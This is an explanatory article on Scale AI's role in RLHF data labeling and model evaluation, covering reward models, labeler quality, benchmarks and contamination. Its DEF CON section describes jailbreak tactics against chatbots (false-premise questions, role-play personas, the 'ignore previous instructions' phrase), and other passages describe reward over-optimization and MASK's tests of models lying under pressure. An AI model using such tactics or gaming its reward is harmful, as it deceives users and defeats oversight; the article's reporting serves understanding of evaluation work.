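# Scale AI's influence on AI alignment practice and model evaluation

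## What Scale AI sells, and how human feedback trains a model

Scale AI is an American company that supplies AI developers with human-made training data and also tests and ranks their models. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in San Francisco in 2016. Its crucial early customers were self-driving car companies, among them Cruise, Lyft and Voyage according to the investor research site Sacra. They needed people to label objects such as pedestrians and curbs in footage from car cameras. Scale later extended this work to text, and its labelers (the people it pays to write, compare or grade model outputs) began helping to train language models. Droege (2026), then the company's interim chief executive, wrote in the post *Ten Years of Scale* that its first decade had involved 15 billion human decisions and over $1 billion in pay to contributors, or about seven cents a decision if both figures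 are accurate.

When it announced a new chief executive in July 2026, Scale AI (2026) named two core businesses: data for the most advanced models, and applications that run on top of them. Scale AI's *Simpson Thacher + Scale* (2026) describes one application, which helps a law firm draft and track the separate agreements investors negotiate when they join a fund. Applications are on track to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO* (2026). Scale also tests models, partly through SEAL, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab it set up in 2023. This puts it in an odd position, because the AI labs whose models it tests also buy its data. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all been customers and had their models tested by Scale, and Meta has owned 49% of the company since June 2025.

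Scale is connected to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training method uses the kind of judgments that Scale's labelers produce.

### From example answers to reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. This teaches it a great deal but doesn't prepare it well to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that has had only this first stage of training. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which received further training of the kind described below,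 names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

The standard procedure has three steps. The usual example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT and an early case of Scale's involvement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork for the 2022 InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

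1. **Example answers.** Labelers write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. Imitation gets the model into the habit of answering, but an example shows only one acceptable response. It carries no information about which other responses would have been nearly as good and which would have been terrible.

2. **Comparisons and a reward model.** Labelers now look at several responses to the same prompt and rank them. People who could never settle whether an answer deserves a five or a six out of seven can often agree on which of two answers is better. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, one sitting yields a lot of data. From the pairs the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model with its final layer altered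 so that it outputs a single number. The number is a score, and training adjusts it to predict which response people would prefer.

3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels at all.

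The third step needs a brake. A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, fitted to the responses that labelers happened to see. An optimizer that pushes hard enough will find text that scores well for bad reasons, a problem known as over-optimization. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that the reinforcement learning started from. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximize on average is

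reward(x, y) − β · ln [ P_new(y given x) / P_start(y given x) ]

Here P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model assign to the response. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times more likely than at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, and the change is worthwhile only if it increases the reward by more than that.

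Developers can also repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's responses and fitting a new reward model to them. Lambert notes that the documentation for Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, lists five rounds of RLHF, and that later models went through many more. Because each round uses new comparisons, a customer that buys labels once is likely to buy them again.

### The preference formula, and what inconsistent labels do to it

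To turn comparisons into scores, reward models generally borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of a response is e^r, where r is its score, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

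The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101. A developer can therefore use reward scores to compare responses to the same prompt, but not to judge whether a single response is good.

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the label:

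loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is σ(1), or about 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the labeler chooses A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the labeler chooses B. Training then adjusts the scores slightly to reduce that loss, widening the gap if the labeler chose A and narrowing it if the labeler chose B. At this gap, a label for B has about 2.7 times as strong an effect as a label for A, because the prediction was further from it.

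The gap settles where the pulls cancel, which for a one-point gap means 73 votes for A and 27 for B. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a work on image-generating models that use the same preference formula, describes the general case, in which training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data. The reward model therefore reproduces how often labelers chose A, whatever their reasons.

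This is why inconsistent labels do damage. Suppose the votes on our pair split evenly. The average loss is 0.81 with the one-point gap and 0.69 when both responses get the same score, so training erases the gap, even if A is better and half of the labelers didn't read the responses.

Suppose careful labelers would choose response A over response B 90% of the time. Their labels alone would produce a score gap of ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points. If 40% of the labels instead came from people clicking at random, A's share would fall to 74% and the gap to about 1.05 points, less than half as large. If A and B were the only possible responses, the starting model gave them equally often and β were 1, reinforcement learning run to its optimum would produce a model that gives A 90% of the time with the careful labels and 74% with the mixed ones.

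The developer can lower β so that even a small gap has a large effect, which works when the gap points the right way. But a lower β also amplifies errors, and if each pair gets a single judgment, random clicking of this sort raises the share of pairs with the worse response on top from 10% to 26%. More labels cost money, but they help because random mistakes tend to cancel out across many similar pairs.

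Mistakes that labelers share are worse, because collecting more labels doesn't cancel them out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard example of a labeler who rewards a confident tone when the answer is wrong. If most labelers do that, the reward model will score confident wrong answers above hesitant correct ones, its loss will look excellent, and reinforcement learning will produce a more confident model. Not every disagreement is a mistake, however. Labelers work under time pressure and from instructions that leave room for interpretation, and two reasonable people may want different things from an answer. The formula can't distinguish a difference of taste from carelessness, because both are recorded as votes for B. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a paper on reward models for role-playing dialogue, lists this sensitivity to noise among the main limitations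 of the Bradley–Terry approach, and the problem is most acute where quality is a matter of taste.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers, who had all passed a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This figure is the chance that two labelers make the same choice, which is a different measure from the 73% in the worked example, and the resemblance is a coincidence. If every pair of responses were equally contentious, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of labelers sided with the majority on each pair, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 points. The researchers considered this rate of agreement quite high for such a difficult task, and it probably was. Still, a little more than one comparison in four would have come out differently if another member of the same team had made it.

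A data supplier can sell quality control as well as labor. Screening, clear instructions and checks on careless work change the win rates in the data, and the reward model learns those win rates.

When a program can check the result, as with a math problem that has one right answer, developers can reward correctness directly, without a model of people's preferences. Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as one part of a longer training process that includes this newer method. RLHF remains the main tool for qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as tone, tact and how much to say.

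### The vocabulary of model testing

People also judge the finished model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI relied mainly on the contractors who had supplied the training data. A model trained to please 40 people can be expected to do well when those same people grade it, so Ouyang and colleagues took two precautions. They drew the test prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and they brought in a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. This is somewhat reassuring, though both groups came from the same two vendors.

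Most comparisons between models use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math problems, and a model's score is the percentage of final answers it gets right. Scores are comparable because every model does the same tasks. But using a fixed set is also a weakness, because once the tasks are published they can end up in training data.

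*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If a web page with a GSM8K problem and its solution ends up in the training text, the model may reproduce the answer without doing any arithmetic, and its score will overstate its math ability. Most contamination of this sort is accidental. A paid labeler who is short of ideas can also cause contamination by copying a published test question into a batch of training examples.

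The usual defense is a *private test set*, a set of questions that the evaluator keeps unpublished. An evaluator might commission 500 new legal questions from practicing attorneys, test every model on them and release only the scores. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for errors and have to trust that nobody passed them to a developer.

*Red-teaming* is trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, as when a tester poses as a novelist to get working instructions for a poison. Unlike a benchmark, it lets the tester adapt, trying a second story when the first one fails. Because the results depend on what the tester thinks to try, one success proves that a weakness exists, but even a hundred failures don't prove that there are none.

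A *third-party evaluator* is an organization that tests a model it did not build, as Scale does when it ranks a Google model. The definition depends only on who built the model, so an evaluator that sells training data to the lab whose model it ranks still counts as a third party.

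## Did Scale make RLHF practical? From GPT-2 to the data business of 2026

Scale's part in RLHF began in 2019, when OpenAI hired it to collect human judgments for an experiment on GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the method would also work on text.

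### The GPT-2 project

The researchers took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and gave it four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles. For each passage, a labeler at Scale saw four outputs and picked the best.

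The style tasks needed little data. Labelers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for happy tone and 86% of the time for description. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference.

Training the model to summarize took 60,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the model's summary to one written by a person for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Yet they slightly preferred the output of a program that just copied the first three sentences. The model also copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, though it had learned to skip greetings and other preamble.

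The model copied partly because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers instructed labelers to penalize false statements but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and because its copied summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries for each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, respectively.

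This doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to a person's summary. Ziegler and colleagues point out that checking whether a summary is copied is very quick, so a labeler who mainly checks for that can work fast. The researchers had failed to notice and penalize this.

Their measurements of agreement fit that account, though only loosely. With four options, two people clicking at random would agree 25% of the time. On the Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler only 38%. We would expect this pattern if the labelers shared a habit that the researchers didn't have. But the sample was only 100 comparisons, and the paper's main text contradicts its appendix by giving 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers. The researchers concluded that data quality was probably the limiting factor in their results.

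### Quality control at 5,000 labels an hour

The project was hard on quality because OpenAI wanted labels while the model was still training. To keep the reward model up to date, the training system kept sending fresh outputs to Scale, and it paused whenever the labels fell behind. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, a post from November 2019, OpenAI needed answers in under 30 minutes and about 5,000 labels an hour. At that speed, 60,000 comparisons take 12 hours. (The title is a little generous, since 5,000 an hour for a full week comes to 840,000.)

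Having labelers check each other's work would have been too slow, so Scale AI used hidden test tasks to keep up quality. *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* sums up the principle behind them as "leverage people we have highest trust in". Scale first trained a small group of trusted labelers, using OpenAI's instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had labeled. This group then labeled many of GPT-2's outputs, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these into the work of its freelancers, who couldn't tell them from real tasks. Software tracked each freelancer's results on the tests, adjusted how many more to send, and filtered out people who did badly.

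The method should work well against careless clicking. If freelancers have to get seven out of ten tests right, someone who picks at random among four options will pass about once in 300 tries.

It works less well against a shared bad habit, because the tests measure agreement with the trusted labelers. If those labelers also preferred copied sentences, a freelancer who judged only by copying would have passed easily. Scale did sometimes compare its labels with the researchers' own, but only with a small number of them.

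Speed made quality control harder in two ways. The tests came from the original GPT-2, so as training changed the model's style, an attentive freelancer could learn to spot them. By the time Scale identified a bad labeler, some of that person's answers had often already been used to train the reward model.

The arrangement also gave labelers no way to alert the researchers to a problem. A programming error once reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever labelers liked least. Because the instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model was soon writing nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested giving labelers something like the cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line.

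OpenAI's main conclusion was that it should collect labels in large batches between rounds of training, when delays do no harm. Batching removed most of the need for the speed Scale had worked hard to provide.

### OpenAI takes over the labelers' training

A year later OpenAI tried summarization again, and this time it managed the labelers itself. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), it recruited people from Scale, from another labeling company, Lionbridge, and from Upwork. OpenAI built its own labeling website and paid by the hour rather than by the comparison. During paid training, new labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept in touch with labelers through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and it dismissed the weakest performers.

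Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures come from choices between two summaries, where chance gives 50%, so they can't be compared directly with those from 2019. The models also improved a great deal. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, and the researchers checked that the model wasn't just copying. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

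The new dataset had about 65,000 comparisons, hardly more than the old one. Its labels were better, but OpenAI also used larger models and changed the training algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, and most of their attempts to filter the data made it worse. Even the less reliable labels were useful once workers had been properly trained, which is an awkward result for anyone who sells quality control.

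OpenAI kept this hands-on approach. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), it often had a second labeler write detailed feedback on the first labeler's work, and the first labeler could reply.

### InstructGPT and its 40 contractors

OpenAI used its own screening test to choose the roughly 40 contractors for its 2022 InstructGPT project. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, and write tactful replies to difficult prompts.

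This small team ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. It also wrote the example answers and nearly nine in ten of the prompts for those answers, because few customers were yet sending GPT-3 the kind of instruction that OpenAI wanted to train on. The team's members agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The second group, which OpenAI hired as a check, reached 77% without taking the screening test, so the test doesn't seem to have made people more consistent.

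The result made RLHF famous. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the extra training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. If "practical" means a large improvement for little money, RLHF was practical by early 2022, with a workforce of a few dozen labelers.

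The researchers were careful to specify whose preferences the model had learned. Their paid labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. OpenAI's own staff wrote the instructions and settled the doubtful cases. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom it had admitted from a waiting list. That list began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group toward people those employees knew.

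One of InstructGPT's faults suggests how much the instructions to labelers mattered. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know, although the pumpkin would explode. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. Scale had supplied some of the labelers, but OpenAI decided what counted as a good answer.

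### How much of the credit belongs to Scale

The case for Scale is better for the years after InstructGPT. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many companies wanted a model like it. They needed far more than 40 people, and the labs had small staffs. Fast Company Middle East describes the labs turning to outside firms, "chief among them Scale AI", for labor and specialists in subjects such as math and science.

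The timing seems to have surprised even Scale, which laid off 20% of its workforce in January 2023. By that August, OpenAI had made it the "preferred partner" for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, according to *Scale AI*, a copy of Wikipedia's article about the company on Kris Yotam's wiki. Scale's revenue was running at $750 million a year in late 2023, up from about $250 million, according to Forbes figures quoted in *Alignment-as-a-service*, a February 2024 post on Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. Lambert had also heard that Scale was working with every major lab.

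That growth is good evidence that Scale was useful. A lab that could order a hundred thousand comparisons from Scale didn't have to recruit, screen and pay hundreds of people in several countries, so it could start much sooner. But the $750 million covers more than RLHF, and it doesn't show that the labs had no alternative.

OpenAI had used Upwork and Lionbridge alongside Scale from 2020. Surge AI, a rival founded that year, grew without outside investors. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge's revenue had passed $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale. If Scale had never existed, Surge or another company would probably have taken most of this business, perhaps a little later.

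Scale did little to make RLHF work as a method, but it played some part in its spread. The labs invented the technique, and OpenAI worked out how to get good labels, largely by supervising labelers more closely than Scale had in 2019. Scale let companies order human feedback in bulk, which probably brought RLHF to more models sooner, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Pay, conditions and lawsuits

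Supplying data in bulk required a very different workforce from OpenAI's 40 contractors. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, put Scale's workforce at 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela, managed through a subsidiary called Remotasks.

Labelers' reported satisfaction varies widely between these groups. In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of the 19 people who replied agreed that their pay was fair, but the survey was voluntary and covered people who could talk to the researchers every day. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, from 2025, describes much less satisfied workers. Contractors complained of pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding sessions and a shortage of work, and many were leaving. The report relied on five current and former contractors and on internal messages, so it can't show how common the complaints were.

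Between December 2024 and January 2025, former workers filed three lawsuits against Scale in California. In two, the workers accused the company of underpaying them and misclassifying them as contractors, which deprived them of employees' protections. In the third, workers said that tasks involving violence and abuse had harmed them psychologically. Scale rejected the accusations.

There are reasons to think some of this made the data worse. Labelers who are short of time or money have a motive to take shortcuts like the one in the GPT-2 project, and OpenAI removed some of that motive when it began to pay by the hour. Hidden tests depend on experienced labelers whom the company trusts, and those labelers are more likely to leave if they are unhappy. There is also direct evidence of bad data. Inc. magazine reported in June 2025, from internal documents, that unqualified contributors had flooded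 a Scale project for Google with what the company itself called spam.

Still, the spam may have had more to do with hasty recruitment than with low pay. OpenAI changed its labelers' pay, training and supervision all at once, so its success in 2020 doesn't show how much pay mattered. Bad conditions plausibly lead to bad labels, but there is little evidence that they do.

### The data business in 2026

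As models improved, the work shifted from comparisons almost anyone can make, such as which of two Reddit summaries is better, to tasks that take an expert, such as judging a difficult proof or a large piece of software. Droege told staff in a July 2025 memo, quoted by Government Technology, that Scale had built up its workforce for generative AI too fast. The company laid people off and merged 16 groups into five, for code, languages, audio, experimental work and "experts".

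Meta, which owns almost half of Scale, has gone further and drafted its own elite engineers to label data, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026), in a reorganization that its chief technology officer called "atrocious". The engineers were furious. If Meta is willing to anger them, it presumably wants judgments that it can't easily buy, even from a supplier in which it has invested billions.

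Scale, meanwhile, has been moving toward applications. Its new chief executive, Francis deSouza, was previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). His first senior appointment is a finance chief who used to work for Spotify. *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (Sina Finance, 2026), which reported that hire, names four of Scale's customers: the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, the Pentagon and Meta, the only one of the four that develops leading AI models.

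Scale once mainly sold data to companies that trained their own models, but it now also trains models for clients. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes a service that adapts freely available models for businesses and government agencies, which includes teaching them to resist misuse. Since a model can look safe by refusing everything, each of Scale's tests pairs a request the model should decline with a similar, legitimate one it should carry out. This is alignment work in a fairly ordinary sense, and Scale has more control over it than it had over InstructGPT.

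Selling data for the most advanced models has become harder for Scale. Some large customers left after Meta's investment, and Scale won't sell to Chinese labs. In a post on the company's blog, *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) says this policy has cost Scale revenue.

On December 3, 2026, Business Insider reported that Scale was cutting its frontier data team. Scale confirmed the restructuring but not the number of jobs, which a person familiar with the matter put in the dozens, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). A spokesperson said that Scale was still investing in frontier data and wanted to serve its customers' "evolving needs". A company that expected rapid growth in its sales to AI labs would be unlikely to start by shrinking the team that serves them, though the spokesperson's account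 may be true, especially if Scale now needs fewer project managers and more specialists.

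## How Scale shaped red-teaming, leaderboards and benchmarks

Scale's influence on public testing began with the Generative Red Team Challenge, held in August 2023 at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas. Scale didn't organize the event, but it built the software that members of the public used to try to make leading chatbots misbehave.

### Public red-teaming at DEF CON

Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as they could, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong or describe an ocean that doesn't exist. They submitted conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and judges awarded points. The organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reported 2,244 participants over two and a half days. Participants held 17,469 conversations with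 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45%, which doesn't match their counts.) According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, an account of the organizers' 2024 report, judges accepted 76% of submissions for bad math and 61% for invented geography, but only 20% of those claiming a model had excused human rights violations. These figures overstate how easily the models failed, because people submitted only the conversations they thought had worked.

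Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times. Asking a question with a false premise was more effective. When one contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the chatbot discussed the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", though Qatar isn't a significant producer. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reproduces the report's key findings, lists role-play among the successful strategies. ITPro Today, however, describes models resisting familiar versions such as the kindly grandmother, so perhaps only those versions had stopped working.

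The results can't show which company had the safest model. The data didn't identify the developer behind each answer, and some developers supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied finished systems with extra filters.

Scale's part was narrower than some people assumed. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organized the event, and Humane Intelligence led the design of the challenges. When the White House announced the event in May, it mentioned an "evaluation platform developed by Scale AI", which made some readers wonder what Scale's method was. Someone helping with the event explained in the comments on *White House Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI*, a forum post, that Scale's app passed messages between people and models, and that people did the evaluating. People from Humane Intelligence, AI Village, Google and Cohere wrote the 2024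 report.

Scale still used the event to promote its business. Its *Test & Evaluation Vision* attributed the company's selection to its "leadership in this space" and announced a paid testing service, which OpenAI was already using for red-teaming.

AI labs had been red-teaming their models privately, and the practice is much older in cybersecurity. DEF CON added a large public version. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) argued that the event "helped to create norms" for continuous outside testing. Mislove worked for the White House, which had promoted the event, but similar events did follow. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes one that Singapore's government held with Humane Intelligence in November 2024. A later contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan drew more than 250,000 attacks on 13 models, and according to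 NIST, the US standards agency, every model failed at least once.

Scale's software mattered less than the event's format. DEF CON's own 2024 follow-up ran on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK government's AI institute, and focused on how to report flaws properly. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls the follow-up "less flashy and more procedural".

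### GSM1k and the case for secret questions

Scale had more control over its next project, which was about contamination. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but OpenAI had published the problems in 2021, so high scores might partly reflect memorization.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had Scale's labelers write a new test, GSM1k, to resemble the old one as closely as possible. A model that had really learned arithmetic should do equally well on both. The Scale team credited the idea to researchers who had rebuilt two image-recognition tests in the same way in 2019.

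The comparison is fair only if the tests are equally hard. Labelers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other labelers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The checks left 1,375 of the 2,108 problems, and the researchers cut these to 1,205 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's.

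They then had people check how closely the new problems matched the old ones. Labelers asked to spot the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, which suggests the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Even so, some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorized some of it. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorized text probably explains only part of the difference. Even the models with the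 largest drops could still solve problems they hadn't seen. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

Mistral's largest model was the one exception among the company's models. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the questions.

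Contamination made the least difference to the best models, the ones people most want to rank, which slightly weakens the case for secret tests. But grade-school math was easy for those models by 2024, and memorization may well matter more on questions they can't otherwise answer.

### The SEAL leaderboards

SEAL published its first leaderboards on May 29, 2024, four weeks after the GSM1k paper. They ranked 11 models on coding, instruction following, math and use of several languages, with GSM1k as the math test. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) promised "private datasets that can't be gamed". Subject experts wrote the questions, and Scale vetted its graders with interviews and tasks with known answers, much as it had screened freelancers for the GPT-2 project.

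Scale keeps its test questions off the internet, but to test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, it has to send the questions there, and the developer can record them. Scale therefore made a model eligible only if its developer's models had never been tested on those questions. Once an OpenAI model had been tested on a set, for example, later OpenAI models were normally barred from that ranking. Scale made exceptions for major launches where it thought the risk was low, but it grayed out those entries and attached a warning.

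Under this rule, a private test set gets used up, so experts have to write new questions for each new generation of models. Scale said it would refresh its rankings several times a year, which is much easier for a company with a large paid workforce than for a university group.

Machine-learning competitions hid their test answers long before Scale used private tests. Scale combined private tests with vetted graders and a rule about earlier exposure. Private tests are now common. The testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps five of the nine tests in its main index private, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, though it may well have done so without Scale's example. Scale said in 2024 that it planned to have trusted outside organizations review its work to keep it accountable.

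SEAL Showdown, which Scale added in 2025, works very differently, ranking models by users' votes between competing answers. The website Chatbot Arena had made this kind of ranking popular two years earlier. Showdown was something of a reversal for Scale, which had complained in 2024 that nobody rigorously checked the expertise of the people behind community rankings.

There are reasonable grounds for ranking models by users' votes. A medical expert is better at spotting a wrong dose, but ordinary users know best which answers they like. Contamination also matters less because users bring their own questions. The risk is that labs will tune their models to please voters, who may reward a confident tone as readily as labelers do.

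### Humanity's Last Exam

By the end of 2024, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, which left little room to tell them apart. Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety responded in January 2025 with a much harder test covering dozens of subjects.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers invited experts around the world to submit problems with short answers that a computer could grade, and offered co-authorship and prizes from a $500,000 pool. Software tested each question on several leading models and accepted it only if they did badly. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 questions that passed this test, and human reviewers chose the exam from these. In April 2025 the organizers settled on 2,500 questions. By then they had paid people to report errors and removed questions that a web search could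 answer, according to Scale AI, and they kept a further set private to check for overfitting.

Difficult tests written by experts already existed. On one, GPQA, people with PhDs in the subject scored 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. The exam's organizers made it broader than these tests through an open call that drew nearly 1,000 contributors. The University of Sydney (2026) reported that *Nature* published the exam that January.

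None of the models tested when Humanity's Last Exam launched reached 10%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 3%. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, at 55.5%. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions without images, so the comparison with the launch scores is approximate, but the improvement is large.

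The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam has held up less well. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, had experts and its own software check the chemistry and biology questions that had no images. It concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points, as quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. FutureHouse blamed the incentives, since contributors earned money and credit for questions that models got wrong. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

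The filter would have let bad questions through even if every contributor had been honest. A model's correct answer is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong, so nearly all questions with wrong official answers pass. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of them passed, those 2,800 questions would make up more than a fifth of the 13,000 that reached reviewers. Reviewers had only a few minutes per question to find them.

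Phan and colleagues ran their own check and, in a revised version of the paper, estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of answers across the exam and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rose to 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's. The two sides' estimates are therefore fairly close, and some of the remaining difference is probably real disagreement among experts. But even 15.4% is high for an exam. If that share of the answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and a model that scores higher probably had access to the answers.

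Artificial Analysis now lists the full exam as a "legacy" test. Its current index uses HLE-Diamond, a subset of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. The disputed answers are a more plausible explanation for the change than saturation, the usual reason for retiring a benchmark, because a top score of 55.5% still leaves room to improve. In an earlier revision of its index, Artificial Analysis replaced three tests as models approached perfect scores but kept this exam, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Cost may also have played a part in the switch, since the subset has less than half as many questions as the firm used before. The subset isn't private, so contamination remains possible.

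### MASK: separating lies from mistakes

Two months after releasing the exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale published MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Developers had often used tests of factual accuracy to measure honesty, but a more knowledgeable model makes fewer false statements even if it is just as likely to say something it "knows" to be false.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking a model about the same fact under different conditions. One of its facts is that the US poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020. A model might be told to act as a politician's spokesperson, with a motive to claim that the rate was under 5%. The researchers record what it says in that role. They also ask it about the rate neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions to check whether its answers are consistent. They treat a consistent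 neutral answer as the model's belief.

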